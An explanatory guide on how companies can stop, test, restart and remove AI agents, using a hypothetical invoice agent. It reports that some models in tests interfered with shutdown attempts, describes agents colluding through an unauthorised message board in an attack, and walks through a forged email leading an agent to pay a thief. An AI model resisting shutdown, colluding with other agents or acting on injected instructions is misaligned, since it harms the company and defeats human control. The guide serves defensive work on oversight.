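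*Stop Means Stop* is a preprint by one independent researcher, who designed the tests, most of the tasks and the remedy. He tested particular versions of each framework, and the developers may since have fixed some of the problems. The tests that don't use a model are the paper's strongest part, because they are small and anyone with the same framework version can repeat them. A company can run similar tests on its own harness before it relies on a "cancel" button.

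### Showing that withdrawn authority has no effects left

A gate can block an action that reaches it, but it doesn't show whether work is still waiting at the bank or the credit firm. Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for reaching quiescence, the state in which no work is outstanding, and proving it has been reached. In their example, two independent sources of authority, A and B, each permit a remote worker to act. In the accounts department, the worker could be bank-check-01, where A is the invoice agent's permission to use it and B is the procurement agent's.

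Before the company withdraws A, work under A queues a message and makes a reservation with an outside service. The company then sends a cancellation and gets a successful reply, revokes the token, and sees that the local process has ended. All three observations are correct, but the message is still in the queue, so the worker can still turn the reservation into a payment.

Deleting the worker would stop the payment but would also interrupt the procurement agent's work, which B still permits. Leaving it alone would let work that began under A continue just because the worker also has B. Zhu and Wang therefore follow the authority behind each piece of work through four steps:

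1. **Retire the authority.** A central record marks A as retired, so nobody can issue or extend permissions under it. It also fixes the list of services to check and of messages already sent under A.
2. **Block its effects at each service.** Every service sets up a barrier and refuses any later action that relies on A. If it accepted an action before the barrier, it issues a receipt for that action.
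3. **Account for the remaining work.** Each task, schedule, credential and reservation that relied on A must end, expire or be blocked. It can continue under B only if B is sufficient by itself and the company authorises the same work again under B.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Each message has a unique number, and the record must show that its destination accepted it, refused it or let it expire.

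The barriers are necessary because services receive notice of the retirement at different times. Without them, retiring A would prevent new permissions but not the use of existing ones. If the bank accepts a payment after the company retires A but before the bank's barrier is in place, the payment goes ahead and the bank has to report it.

The message numbers also keep the company from overlooking a request in transit. The credit firm's queue can be empty when the company checks it, and bank-check-01 can then correctly report that it has nothing left to send, while a request is still travelling from bank-check-01 to the queue. The company can detect that request because its records show a message sent without a matching outcome.

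Under the third step, a task that needs both A and B must stop once A is retired, a case that VERA doesn't cover.

The protocol then returns one of three results. "Quiescent" means that the evidence is complete and A can cause nothing new. "Not quiescent" means that the company has found something still active, such as a schedule that nobody has disabled. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing, for example because the bank hasn't replied. A missing reply doesn't count as success, however long the company waits.

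Some services can never support a "quiescent" result. For example, a bank with no pending payments can look identical from outside to one with a payment due tomorrow. If the bank neither lists pending payments nor blocks them, a company cannot tell the two cases apart, whatever evidence it gathers elsewhere. A company that wants a firm answer must therefore ask the bank for one of those functions before letting an agent send payments there.

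Zhu and Wang tested a working version in 17 scenarios, and all 17 produced the expected result. In the most useful comparison, a worker program had already scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it:

| What the controller did | Scenarios | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Sent only a cancellation, which the worker acknowledged | 2 | The service accepted it both times |
| Also retired the authority | 1 | The service accepted it |
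| Retired the authority and set up the barrier | 2 | The service refused it both times |

The barrier also held after a restart and against a program that had loaded its records before the authority was retired. A separate checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 deliberately falsified records.

However, the "service" was a local program, and the tests contacted no real bank, queue or agent protocol. The authors also wrote the scenarios and the checker. The results show that the software follows its own rules, but not that outside companies would be willing or able to provide the barriers and receipts it needs.

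Even a valid certificate of quiescence has a narrow meaning. Some programs may still be running, such as bank-check-01, which may be working for the procurement agent. The invoice agent may have unfinished tasks, and its earlier actions may still be in effect. The certificate also doesn't cover services missing from the list. If the bank accepted the $9,000 payment before its barrier and issued a receipt, the result can be "quiescent" at 5:55 p.m. even if the money doesn't leave until 6 p.m.

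### An ordered stop for the invoice agent

The company can use the same ideas without waiting for its bank to adopt a new protocol. To suspend the invoice agent completely, its stop software could follow this sequence:

1. **Refuse new calls.** The gateway refuses calls from the invoice agent and bank-check-01, except for a few seconds to finish a half-made change to a supplier record. The agent's process keeps running for now, so its regular signal continues and doesn't wake the standby copy.
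2. **Hold waiting payments.** The software asks the bank for every payment that the agent has queued, and puts each one on hold or withdraws it.
3. **Disable restarts and schedules.** This covers the standby copy, the hosting platform's automatic restart and tonight's run of approved invoices.
4. **Hold the company's own queues.** The software keeps the messages so that investigators can read them, but no program may act on them.
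5. **Revoke the credentials.** The mailbox token, the database certificate and the payment key all go, along with anything that could obtain new ones.
6. **Cancel work at other organisations.** The software sends a cancellation to the credit firm's agent and records the reply, without treating it as proof.
7. **Save the agent's state and end its process.** Investigators may need the contents of its memory, and a later restart may need its unfinished tasks.
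8. **Match requests with outcomes.** The software compares the gateway's record with the logs of the database, the bank and the credit firm, and looks for any request without a known result.
9. **Record the result.** It reports the stop as quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate, and names whatever is still open.

The stop software can carry out several steps at once, but some must come before others. It has to disable the standby copy before it ends the process. If the bank allowed payments to be withdrawn only with the key that created them, revoking that key before dealing with the queue would leave the company unable to withdraw the queued payments. The stop software therefore needs its own credential at the bank that can list, hold and withdraw payments but can't create them.

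If the bank allows it, holding payments is better than withdrawing them. A hold gives a clerk time to compare each account number with the contract and release the genuine payments before 6 p.m. If the company withdraws everything and the alarm was false, clerks have to re-enter the payments, and some suppliers may be paid late.

What the software can do about the $9,000 depends on where the payment is at 5:50 p.m.:

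| State of the payment | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In the company's own queue | Hold the message | The bank never receives it |
| Sent to the bank, with no reply yet | Look it up by its reference number | Indeterminate until the bank answers |
| Accepted for the 6 p.m. batch | Hold or withdraw it | The money stays if the bank confirms before 6 p.m. |
| Already sent by the bank | Alert the treasurer, who asks the bank to recall it | The money may be gone, even if the agent can do nothing more |

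A missing reply from the bank is especially easy to mishandle. If the harness treats it as a failed payment and sends the payment again, the bank may pay twice. During a stop, the software should look up the original payment and never resend it.

The bank's deadline also determines when a person has to step in. If the bank hasn't confirmed the withdrawal by 5:53 p.m., the software should alert the treasurer, who then has seven minutes to phone the bank before the deadline. The treasurer needs the payment's reference number, the amount and the name of someone at the bank who can remove a payment from the batch, so the company should put that person's contact details in the agent's register entry.

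## Testing the stop and guarding against its own failures

Stopping the invoice agent takes nine steps and relies on several outside organisations, so one outdated detail can leave the stop incomplete. The bank may have replaced the payment key, for example, or the person who can remove a payment from a batch may have changed jobs. A company can find such faults by stopping the agent when nothing is wrong. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this a stand-down drill. The organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to every system and is no longer doing anything. The article advises against giving agents any access until the organisation is sure they will stop.

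### Planting a harmless breach

An automatic stop is triggered when an agent breaks a rule, so the drill should make the agent break that rule instead of having someone press the stop button. At the hypothetical company, the security team adds ten fictitious suppliers to the database, using bank accounts that the company owns. A clerk then tells the invoice agent to change all ten account numbers. The instruction comes from a clerk because the model might detect and ignore a forged email, which would end the drill before it tested the switch.

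If everything works, the first three changes succeed. The gateway refuses the fourth and makes the invoice agent and its sub-agent read-only. After the sixth refusal, the software suspends the invoice agent and begins the full stop. At 5 writes a second, this takes less than two seconds. If the agent stops sending changes before then, a script can send the remaining calls under the agent's identity.

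The team should decide in advance what counts as a failure:

| What to measure | How | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the last effect | Find the agent's last change in the database's and the bank's own logs, and count from the first planted change | Any change after 10 seconds |
| Surviving credentials | Try each of the agent's credentials from another machine | Any service that accepts one |
| Surviving sub-agents | Look for tasks, schedules and calls that began under the invoice agent | Anything still running |
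| Interrupted business work | Count delayed invoices, late payments and hours of manual work | A payment that misses its deadline |

The drill software can measure how long a credential keeps working after a stop by copying the agent's newest access token just beforehand. It then uses the copy to edit a fictitious supplier's record once a second until the database rejects the edit. Reading the record would be a weaker test, because a service may block changes and still allow reads. The copy gives real access, so the software should delete it as soon as the drill ends.

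The last row of the table also helps the company choose better triggers. The head of accounts had guessed that a needless stop costs $500. If the drill shows that it costs $2,000, and waiting for a person would cost $40,000, the threshold for an automatic stop rises from 1.2% to 4.8%.

A drill on a copy of the agent takes few resources and can run every night. But the copy may lack the forgotten key or standby process that would defeat a real stop, so the company also needs to drill the live agent occasionally. Someone must be able to cancel a live drill, and clerks must be ready to pay urgent invoices by hand.

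### Groups of agents, outages and the busiest hour

A drill with a single agent can miss what agents do together. According to an investigation by the non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research into the July attack on Hugging Face, cited by Homeland Security News Wire, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 then took part in the attack. OpenAI says they were research systems with reduced safeguards, so a company's agents may be much less likely to behave this way. But even in ordinary cooperation, another agent can undo a stop by picking up the unfinished task.

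In the accounts department, the drill should therefore run while the procurement agent is also using bank-check-01. The planted account numbers appear nowhere else, so the team can search for them in every other system over the next day. If one appears in an order the procurement agent wrote, the invoice agent's work continued after the agent was stopped.

The team should also repeat the drill with one part of the stop switched off each time: the identity service, the register, one gateway, or the connection that carries revocation messages. The software passes if it still stops the agent by another route or reports that it couldn't confirm the stop. It fails if it reports success just because a message reached its receiver. Liu, Yu and Zhang produced this fault in their tests.

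Testing at the busiest hour matters because stop orders may have to compete with ordinary traffic. If a gateway handles 200 calls a second and has 2,000 waiting, an order that joins the end of the queue takes 10 seconds to reach the front, long enough for the invoice agent to make 50 writes. The company can replay recorded month-end traffic on its test copy to check that stop orders go first. It should also hold at least one live drill on a Thursday afternoon, when the supplier payments are due, because a quiet Monday would be a poor test of whether two clerks can take over.

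### What a series of successful drills proves

If a stop fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent drills all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*, as with false alarms.

| Drills without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
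| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A company that runs one drill a month for a year without a failure still can't rule out that one stop in five would fail. Thirty successful drills in a row are better evidence, because a switch that failed 10% of the time would pass all 30 only about 4% of the time.

From the same 30 drills, the company can also be about 95% confident that at least 90% of stops finish within the longest time it measured. The average would be misleading because the slowest stops cause most of the damage.

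Suppose the company has to stop the invoice agent twice a year, and each failed stop costs $300,000, the loss from an hour at full speed. Failed stops would cost an average of $60,000 a year at a 10% failure rate, but $6,000 at 1%. Another 270 successful drills, for 300 in total, would rule out most of that extra $54,000 loss, so they are worth paying for if each costs less than about $200. At ten minutes each on a test copy, all 300 drills would take 50 hours.

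These figures hold only if the drills are independent and the system stays the same, and often neither is true. Three hundred drills run in one afternoon all use the same healthy network. If the stop fails whenever the identity service is down, and the service was up all afternoon, every drill succeeds and the company learns nothing about that fault. Each important condition needs its own series of drills, because a mixed series may test some conditions too few times. If only 5 of 30 successful drills took place during an outage, the failure rate during outages could still be as high as 45%.

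One failure in 30 drills raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 15%. But the company will presumably repair the fault, and the other 29 results will then come from a system that no longer exists. Earlier results also become outdated when the company updates the gateway or gives the agent a new tool. The team should therefore run a fresh series of drills on the test copy after every such change.

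Even a perfect series of test results covers only the breaches the team thought to plant. It shows how reliably the switch works once a rule fires, but not how often the rules would detect a new kind of fraud.

### How a kill switch can fail

| Failure | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The switch goes down together with the systems it controls | Run a second switch with another provider, with its own sign-in and copy of the register | Another hosting bill and another copy to keep accurate |
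| The switch fails open | Refuse payments and bank-detail changes when the gateway can't check them | Agents stand idle during outages |
| The agent can edit its own rules | Keep the switch, rules and logs outside the agent's permissions | Slower changes to the rules |
| An intruder uses the switch to halt the business | Limit how many agents each account can stop | A delay before a large but genuine stop |
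| A bad rule stops every agent | Introduce rules gradually and cap the number of agents each can stop | Slower protection against an attack on many agents |

**A shared outage** can leave agents running when nobody can stop them. If the stop software runs in the same cloud account as the invoice agent, a fault in that account's sign-in system may lock out the operators while the agent keeps running. A second way to stop the agent helps, but it helps less if both methods can fail for the same reason. If each method fails in 5% of stops and the failures are unrelated, both fail together 0.25% of the time. If a fifth of each method's failures have a common cause, both fail about 1.2% of the time, almost five times as often. The two methods should therefore have as little in common as possible, with separate cloud providers, administrator accounts and update software.

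A gateway **fails open** if it allows actions when it can't reach the service that holds the stop rules, and **fails closed** if it refuses them. It should fail closed for payments and changes of bank details, because a thief may be able to overload the service deliberately. Suppose the service is down 0.1% of the time, or about 9 hours a year, and an idle hour costs $100. Failing closed then costs about $900 a year. Suppose also that there are two breaches a year, and that each one the rules miss loses $300,000. Failing open costs an average of $600 a year if the breaches happen at random times, but about $60,000 a year if one breach in ten involves a thief who can overload the service. The gateway can fail open for reading invoices, so that some work continues during an outage.

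**Access to the rules** is dangerous even without an attacker, because some models in tests have interfered with attempts to shut them down. The switch must therefore be outside the agent's permissions.

Indirect permissions are easy to miss. An agent that maintains cloud systems may be unable to edit the rule file but able to restart the gateway with last month's settings. The security team can list everything the agent's accounts can change, then everything those systems can change in turn, until the list stops growing. If the gateway, the rules, the register or the logs appear on the list, the team has to remove a permission that leads there. In each drill, the team should also try to edit the rules with the agent's own credentials, and the drill should fail if any attempt succeeds. The head of accounts and the security team can still raise the limit for the year-end clean-up, but they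 can't ask an agent to do it, which is less convenient.

An intruder who steals a clerk's account can do less damage if that account can suspend only the agents in the clerk's own department. Suspending more than five agents should also require a second person's approval, but the first few stops never should, because a two-minute wait for approval costs $10,000 if a misled agent is losing $5,000 a minute. If one sender's emails cause two false stops, the mail system can hold that sender's messages for a clerk to review while the agent processes the rest.

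### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

The best-known example of a faulty automatic safeguard is the update that CrowdStrike sent on 19 July 2024 to Falcon, its security program for Windows computers. The update, which involved no AI agent, crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. It was a small file of detection rules, which CrowdStrike sent out automatically so that Falcon could recognise new methods of attack.

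According to CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published the following month, rules of this type could check 21 values, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted anything as the 21st value, so Falcon never read it and CrowdStrike's tests didn't expose the mismatch. A rule in the July file did check the 21st value, so Falcon tried to read a value that wasn't there. Because Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, the error crashed Windows as well as Falcon.

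CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't start normally to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Customers could delay new versions of Falcon but not new rule files, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once. The company promised to release these files in stages and give customers more control over when they receive them.

A stop rule for agents is also a short text that takes effect on many systems without anyone's approval. It needs even more care, because it can halt the business without any software fault. If someone types "three changes a day" instead of "three changes a minute", the software will correctly stop every agent that edits supplier records, perhaps within hours. The company should therefore test a changed number as thoroughly as a changed program. It should also be able to withdraw a rule without using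 any account or agent the rule can suspend, or it will have the same trouble as the owners of the crashed computers.

### Limiting how many agents one rule can stop

After a trial in audit mode, the company can apply a new rule to one of its 50 similar agents on the first day, five on the second and all 50 on the third. If the rule wrongly stops every agent it applies to, the company loses $500 rather than the $25,000 it would lose by starting with all 50. The other agents go without the new protection for up to two days, which may be too long if an attack is already under way. In that case, the company can apply the rule to all 50 at once but set it to hold their payments instead of stopping the agents.

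A cap on automatic suspensions protects the company from faults that the gradual introduction missed. For instance, a rule might be allowed to suspend at most five agents in ten minutes before a person has to approve more. If each of the 50 agents had two false stops a week at random times, there would be about one false stop every 100 minutes. Six within ten minutes would almost never happen by chance, so reaching the cap points to a bad rule, a shared batch of work or an attack on many agents, any of which a person should look at.

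The cap can protect an attacker. If someone has misled all 50 agents and the software suspends only five, the other 45 lose $225,000 a minute, or $2.25 million in the ten minutes a person takes to respond. Once the rule reaches the cap, it should therefore apply a milder response to the remaining agents. If the gateway limits each of them to one write a minute, the loss over those ten minutes falls to about $7,500. If the alarm is false, slowing 45 agents for ten minutes hardly disrupts the business.

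The cap should apply to rules that infer a problem from an agent's behaviour. It shouldn't block a stop ordered by an authorised person or one triggered by the confirmed theft of a blueprint's secret.

### How ready companies say they are

Surveys suggest that most companies have no fast automatic stop to test, but the figures vary widely. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports on a survey by Salt Labs, and Infosecurity Magazine on one by the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge* covers a Harris Poll survey of chief information officers (CIOs), and the security company Kiteworks published its own results in Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026). In every case, the sponsor sells products for controlling AI or protecting data:

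| Survey and sponsor | Sample | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Labs, for Salt Security | More than 380 security and technology professionals | They can automatically stop an agent that starts behaving unexpectedly in production | 17.5% |
| EMA, for Cequence | 202 technology and security leaders | They can detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, using automated mechanisms | 32.2% |
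| Harris Poll, for Dataiku | 685 CIOs in eight countries | They could "reliably identify and contain" an agent "across environments" within one to two hours | 10% |
| Kiteworks | 459 security, compliance and technology professionals | They have deployed an AI kill switch | 21% or 30% |

Chance doesn't explain the differences. If every sample were random, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points for EMA, 4 for Salt Labs and 2 for Harris Poll, so their ranges wouldn't overlap.

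The wording of the questions probably explains more. Harris Poll allowed the most time and got the lowest figure, most likely because a CIO had to be able to contain an agent reliably and in every environment to answer yes. A company that can suspend an agent in one system within a minute could truthfully say yes to EMA and no to Harris Poll. According to Decideo's *Etude Dataiku* (2026), 47% of the CIOs in the Harris Poll survey had deactivated more than 20 agents that year, but retiring an unwanted agent on a planned date is much easier than stopping a misbehaving one everywhere within two hours.

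EMA's question combined speed with automation, so a team that could stop an agent by hand in three minutes had no obvious answer to choose. Another 54.5% of respondents needed hours and manual steps. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* adds that 8% would discover the problem at a scheduled review and 4% only after measurable harm. EMA also found that 47% of respondents lacked a reliable inventory of their agents, so some of the 32.2% may be describing only the agents they know about.

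The samples differ too. According to Cequence, EMA surveyed only organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were already deploying or evaluating agents. In the Salt Labs survey, about 14% of respondents had no agents at all. If those respondents were asked about automatic stops and all answered no, the share answering yes among companies that use agents would be about 20% instead of 17.5%.

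The Kiteworks figures need the most caution. The report puts the share of companies with a kill switch at 21% in its text and 30% in a table. A note defines the 30% as companies with a formal, documented ability to terminate an agent on demand, and says that some may have a written policy without tested automation. However, the company's blog post *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing* (2026) makes a different claim, that 79% lack a "tested" kill switch. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* repeats this claim, saying the 79% lack a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

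Kiteworks also reports that 23% of organisations with AI in production have never tested their ability to terminate an agent. The other 77% have not necessarily tested theirs, since far fewer say they have a kill switch. The blog post claims that readiness got worse, based on a comparison with an earlier Kiteworks survey of 225 people, in which 40% reported having a kill switch. The two surveys sampled different people, so the decline may not reflect any change inside companies.

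Some surveys measure what companies do rather than what they can do. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that when an agent exceeds its permitted scope, 11% of respondents automatically block it, 38% require human approval and 24% require a log entry. A company that requires approval may have a working automatic switch that it has chosen not to use.

Survey answers also depend on who responds. In a survey by the software company Monte Carlo, 82% of senior leaders said they had clear authority to intervene, yet half of those leaders had already discovered an agent using data or systems they didn't know about. The people who build agents were more likely to learn of a fault from a customer's complaint or manual work than from automatic detection. In EMA's survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access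 than they needed, but only about a third gave agents the least access necessary.

Organisations' confidence in their security may be a poor indicator of how safe they are. Harness, which sells tools for releasing software, found no statistically significant relationship between that confidence and whether an organisation had experienced a security incident.

These surveys can show that many people responsible for agents doubt they could stop one quickly, but not what share of stops would succeed, because respondents described their own systems and nobody checked their answers. The answers are also likely to be biased in opposite directions, since a sponsor that sells controls benefits from a low figure and a CIO may not want to admit to having no control.

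Kiteworks' blog post suggests that a company ask when it last tested its kill switch, how long the test took, and what broke. After a drill, the accounts department could answer with the date, the time taken in seconds, and a list of the credentials that still worked.

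## Restarting an agent or removing it for good

After a drill, the company can switch the invoice agent back on as soon as the results are recorded. After a real breach, the company has to repair the damage before deciding whether to restart the agent or remove it. Suppose the forged email led the agent to pay a thief, and the stop software has suspended the agent.

### Preserving the evidence

Wiping the agent's container and memory would probably get rid of the fault, but it would also destroy the best record of how the fault arose. Before anyone changes anything, the security team should copy:

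- the logs of the gateway, the database, the bank and the mail provider, starting with whichever expires soonest
- the agent's saved notes, instructions and unfinished tasks
- its configuration, including the model version, tool descriptions, permissions and stop rules in force that day
- the forged email itself

The copies belong in storage that neither the agent nor its operators can edit.

The agent's directory entry needs protection too. If an administrator removes the refund tool from it the next morning, investigators may be unable to tell whether the agent had the tool during the theft. *SCIM Agent Governance Extension* (Kushwaha, 2026) proposes a "quarantined" state, separate from ordinary suspension. Services must block all the agent's access and revoke its tokens, and nobody may edit its record until an authorised review releases it. The record still shows the agent's owners and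 sub-agents as they were when the company detected the breach. Kushwaha works for Oracle, but the proposal is an individual draft, not an adopted standard.

### Repairing what the agent did

The team next lists every change the agent completed and decides what to do about each. It can reverse some changes, such as a false account number. It can only compensate for others. If the agent paid a genuine supplier twice, the company can deduct the extra amount from the next payment. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) note in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that restoring a system to an earlier version doesn't take back a message it has already sent, so a misleading email needs a correction.

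The supplier records need to be corrected first, because any payment made before then could go to the thief again. Restoring the whole database from last night's copy would erase the clerks' work since then. It is safer for the software to go through the agent's changes one at a time and restore the old account number only if the current number is still the one the agent wrote, so that it doesn't overwrite a clerk's correction.

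Suppose the agent made three payments of $9,000, each meant for a different supplier:

| Payment to the thief | What the company does | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Pending in the bank's evening batch | Withdraws it and pays the supplier's real account | Nothing |
| Completed and recoverable, because the thief's bank has frozen the money | Asks its own bank to recover the money, and pays the supplier meanwhile | $9,000 until the money comes back |
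| Completed and lost, because the thief has withdrawn the money | Reports the theft to the police and its insurer, and pays the supplier | $9,000, unless the insurer pays |

Paying a thief doesn't normally settle an invoice, so the company still owes the suppliers $27,000. Until the frozen money comes back, the company is $18,000 out of pocket. The treasurer shouldn't count on that money, since the other bank may refuse to return it.

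The company also has to tell the people affected. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an outsider may need to know only which action involved them, on whose authority the agent acted, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction. The company could send a supplier a short letter saying that its software changed the supplier's account number on Tuesday and that a clerk has restored it. The letter would also say when the payment will arrive and whom to call.

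Few agent products seem to come with a repair procedure. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly showed tool controls, but only 2 clearly showed a way to recover from a wrong action, and only 1 clearly showed a way for affected people to challenge an action. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their technical detail, and developers may have controls they don't publish, but a company should still expect to write its own procedure.

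### Conditions for a restart

The head of accounts and a security engineer both have to approve the restart. Before they sign, they should see evidence that the team has found the cause, narrowed the agent's permissions, checked its memory and issued new credentials.

A forged email is only part of the cause, because the agent also had to treat the email as genuine and be able to act on it alone. The team can test its explanation by giving the same email to two copies of the agent on a test system, one with the original memory and settings and one with the repairs. If the original copy doesn't repeat the mistake, the team probably hasn't found the whole cause. If the original copy changes the account number in all 20 runs and the repaired copy never does, the repair probably works, although 20 clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

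That remaining doubt is a good reason to narrow the agent's permissions. If the restarted agent can only propose new account numbers, and a clerk phones the supplier before entering them, the clerk can catch another forged email before any money is stolen.

Memory is harder to check. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers related to agents that save and reuse what they learn. They point out that blocking one harmful action doesn't repair its cause. A repair has to cover every place where the bad information might be used again, because an attacker needs only one route that works. They found little evidence on whether repairs reach information derived from a bad entry or last once the agent starts learning again.

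For example, the invoice agent might have saved the thief's account number, then a summary that the supplier had changed banks, and then a general rule that this supplier's requests don't need a phone call. A search for the account number would find the first note but miss the rule. The team should review everything the agent wrote after the email arrived, along with anything other agents copied from it. If nobody can trace the copies, discarding all notes from that period is safer, though the agent will have to relearn some harmless facts.

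The agent needs new credentials because someone may have copied the old ones. In Kushwaha's draft, a quarantined agent normally returns to ordinary suspension before anyone reactivates it, so closing the investigation and restarting the agent are separate decisions. The two approvers should record their names, the evidence they saw and any remaining doubts. They could also limit the agent to one write a minute on its first day.

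### Automatic restarts and old backups

An automatic restart skips all these checks. The forged email may still be in the mailbox, so the agent can read it again and repeat the mistake. If software stops the agent 7.1 seconds after each breach begins, and a badly designed recovery script restores its access 30 seconds later, the cycle repeats about 97 times an hour. Even though every stop works, the agent makes about 3,400 writes and loses about $57,000 every hour. A hosting platform may restart a crashed agent automatically, but it should never lift a suspension.

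Restoring an old version of the agent can be just as dangerous. Last week's backup may contain the bad note if the first forged email arrived earlier than anyone realised. It may also contain a permission the company has since revoked. Zhu and Wang describe how a restored agent can present its old identifier and authorisation record, which still match each other, and regain its authority.

Restoring an agent from a backup can also reset its spending limit. If the agent has used $40,000 of a $50,000 daily cap and somebody restores a copy from that morning, its counter returns to zero and it can spend another $50,000, for a total of $90,000 in one day. Zhu and Wang propose treating every restored copy as a new agent. The company may reuse the old code, but the copy gets a new identity and needs a new authorisation decision. Old permissions stay revoked, and money already spent still counts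 against the cap. This works only if the gateway, which already keeps the record of revocations, also holds the spending total.

Zhu and Wang's software made the expected decision in all 32 test cases, which they designed themselves, and behaved correctly in 16 simulated crashes. The protection covers only actions that pass through the checkpoint.

### Deleting the agent's accounts through SCIM

If the team can't find the cause, or clerks can do the work more cheaply, the company should remove the agent permanently. The company's identity service can start by sending a deletion request to each connected service through SCIM, a standard for managing accounts.

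*SCIM Protocol Specification* (Hunt, 2015) requires a service that has deleted an account to answer "not found" to any later SCIM request about it. But the service may keep the record internally, and the rules for deletion don't mention keys or tokens, so a "not found" answer doesn't prove that the agent's key has stopped working. Deletion also frees the old name for reuse. If a shared folder still grants access to "invoice-agent-01" by name, a new account with that name could inherit the access.

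Many identity services don't request deletion. *(2024 March) Update to SCIM API DELETE Request* (2024), a notice from the online whiteboard company Mural, says that Okta only deactivates accounts and that Microsoft Entra keeps a deleted account for 30 days before removing it permanently. A reply to Foret's *Question about PATCH or DELETE user in a SCIM implementation* (2025) on a Microsoft forum explains that Entra marks a user's account in an application as inactive when a company withdraws the user's access. Both sources concern people's accounts, and the products may have changed, but a company should check what its own identity service sends.

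Wahl, Zollner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)*, propose a standard record for agents but let each service decide what to do with an inactive one. One service might end the agent's sessions at once, while another only blocks new sign-ins. Kushwaha's extension would settle this for permanent removal by requiring services to revoke all tokens when an agent enters its final state, "archived". Nobody could reactivate an archived agent, so a company that needed one again would create a new agent with a new record.

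### Removing everything else

SCIM doesn't reach services that the agent signed in to directly, so the removal software has to work through the register entry:

1. **Deal with unfinished work.** In a planned retirement, the agent takes no new invoices and finishes those it has before losing access, because, as Kovrr's *Decommissioning AI Agents* (2026) warns, revoking access first can leave half-written records. After a breach, the stop has already dealt with this.
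2. **Cancel keys and consents.** These include the bank's payment key, the mailbox permission and any consents that clerks gave.
3. **Remove access-list entries.** Shared folders, groups and supplier portals may still name the agent.
4. **Disable schedules and callbacks.** A callback is an address that an outside service contacts when something happens, such as a payment clearing, and it could start the agent's old code.
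5. **Change the secrets the agent could read.** If it had access to a shared password store, cancelling its own key doesn't make it safe to keep using the other passwords there.
6. **Refuse its identifiers at the gateway permanently.** Kovrr, which sells software for managing AI systems, notes that any later attempt then appears in the log and can reveal a credential that everyone missed.
7. **Archive or delete its stored data**, including search indexes built from the mailbox.
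8. **Mark it as retired in the register**, so that nobody reuses its name.

The software can complete some of these steps itself, but for others it can only send a request:

| What to remove | What the company's software can finish | What outsiders must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Directory entry and database certificate | Delete the entry and block the certificate | Nothing |
| Mailbox permission | Withdraw the consent | The mail provider has cancelled existing tokens |
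| Payment key | Send the cancellation | The bank has cancelled this key and has issued no others |
| Access-list entries | Remove those in the company's own systems | Supplier portals have removed theirs |
| Schedules and callbacks | Disable the company's own | The bank and the credit firm have removed theirs |
| Stored data | Archive or delete the company's copies | The credit firm and the model's developer have deleted theirs, where the contract requires it |

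If the bank doesn't reply, the register should list the agent as "removal pending" and name the person responsible for following up with the bank.

### Checking that no credential still works

A scanner can check a removal by repeating the credential test from the drills with copies of all the agent's old credentials, which the security team put in secure storage beforehand. The scanner has to contact each service directly because the gateway now refuses the agent's calls. If any service accepts a credential, the removal is incomplete.

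The scanner should check why a service refused a credential. In SCIM, for example, error 401 means that the credential is missing or invalid, while error 403 means that it doesn't permit the action, so a 403 may come from a working credential that has lost one permission but kept others. If the service doesn't respond, the result is unknown. The scanner should also try a credential that is supposed to work. If the service refuses that one too, the test is probably broken.

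The team should repeat the scan after the longest-lived token is due to expire, and again after any period for restoring the account ends. It can then destroy the copies. The scan can't find a key that nobody recorded, so the team also needs each issuer's list of active credentials.

Vendors may not check that a removed agent has no credentials left. Kovrr repeats a claim that none of the agent-identity products launched at the 2026 RSA Conference, a large security trade fair, could confirm this. The claim matches VentureBeat's (2026) comparison table of Cisco, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks. In the table, all four could discover running agents, but none verified that a removed agent's credentials were gone.

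VentureBeat doesn't describe any test behind that row. The table only names a discovery feature for each company, and Palo Alto Networks' feature depended on an acquisition that wasn't yet complete. The row is therefore a reporter's assessment of four vendors' products at the time of the conference, and the products may have improved since. A buyer can check whether a product removes an agent's credentials by asking the vendor to remove a live test agent and then scanning for them. The test agent should have a key from a service that the vendor's product doesn't manage, because removal is most likely to fail there.

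### What remains after a successful removal

Even when every credential is dead, the agent may still affect how people work. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, calls such leftovers "AI debris" and divides them into six kinds. The accounts department might find all of them:

| Kind of debris | Question to ask | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Do records still contain the system's judgements? | A supplier still has the agent's "high risk" label |
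| Procedural | Does the workflow still assume the system exists? | Clerks skip a check that the agent used to make |
| Capability | Can staff still do the work without it? | Nobody remembers how to match orders with invoices |
| Accountability | Does a named person own the remaining repairs? | Nobody answers a supplier's complaint |
| Equity | Is anyone still suffering from its past decisions? | A small supplier is still waiting for money that the agent withheld |
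| Legitimacy | Do outsiders still distrust the organisation? | Suppliers question every message about bank details |

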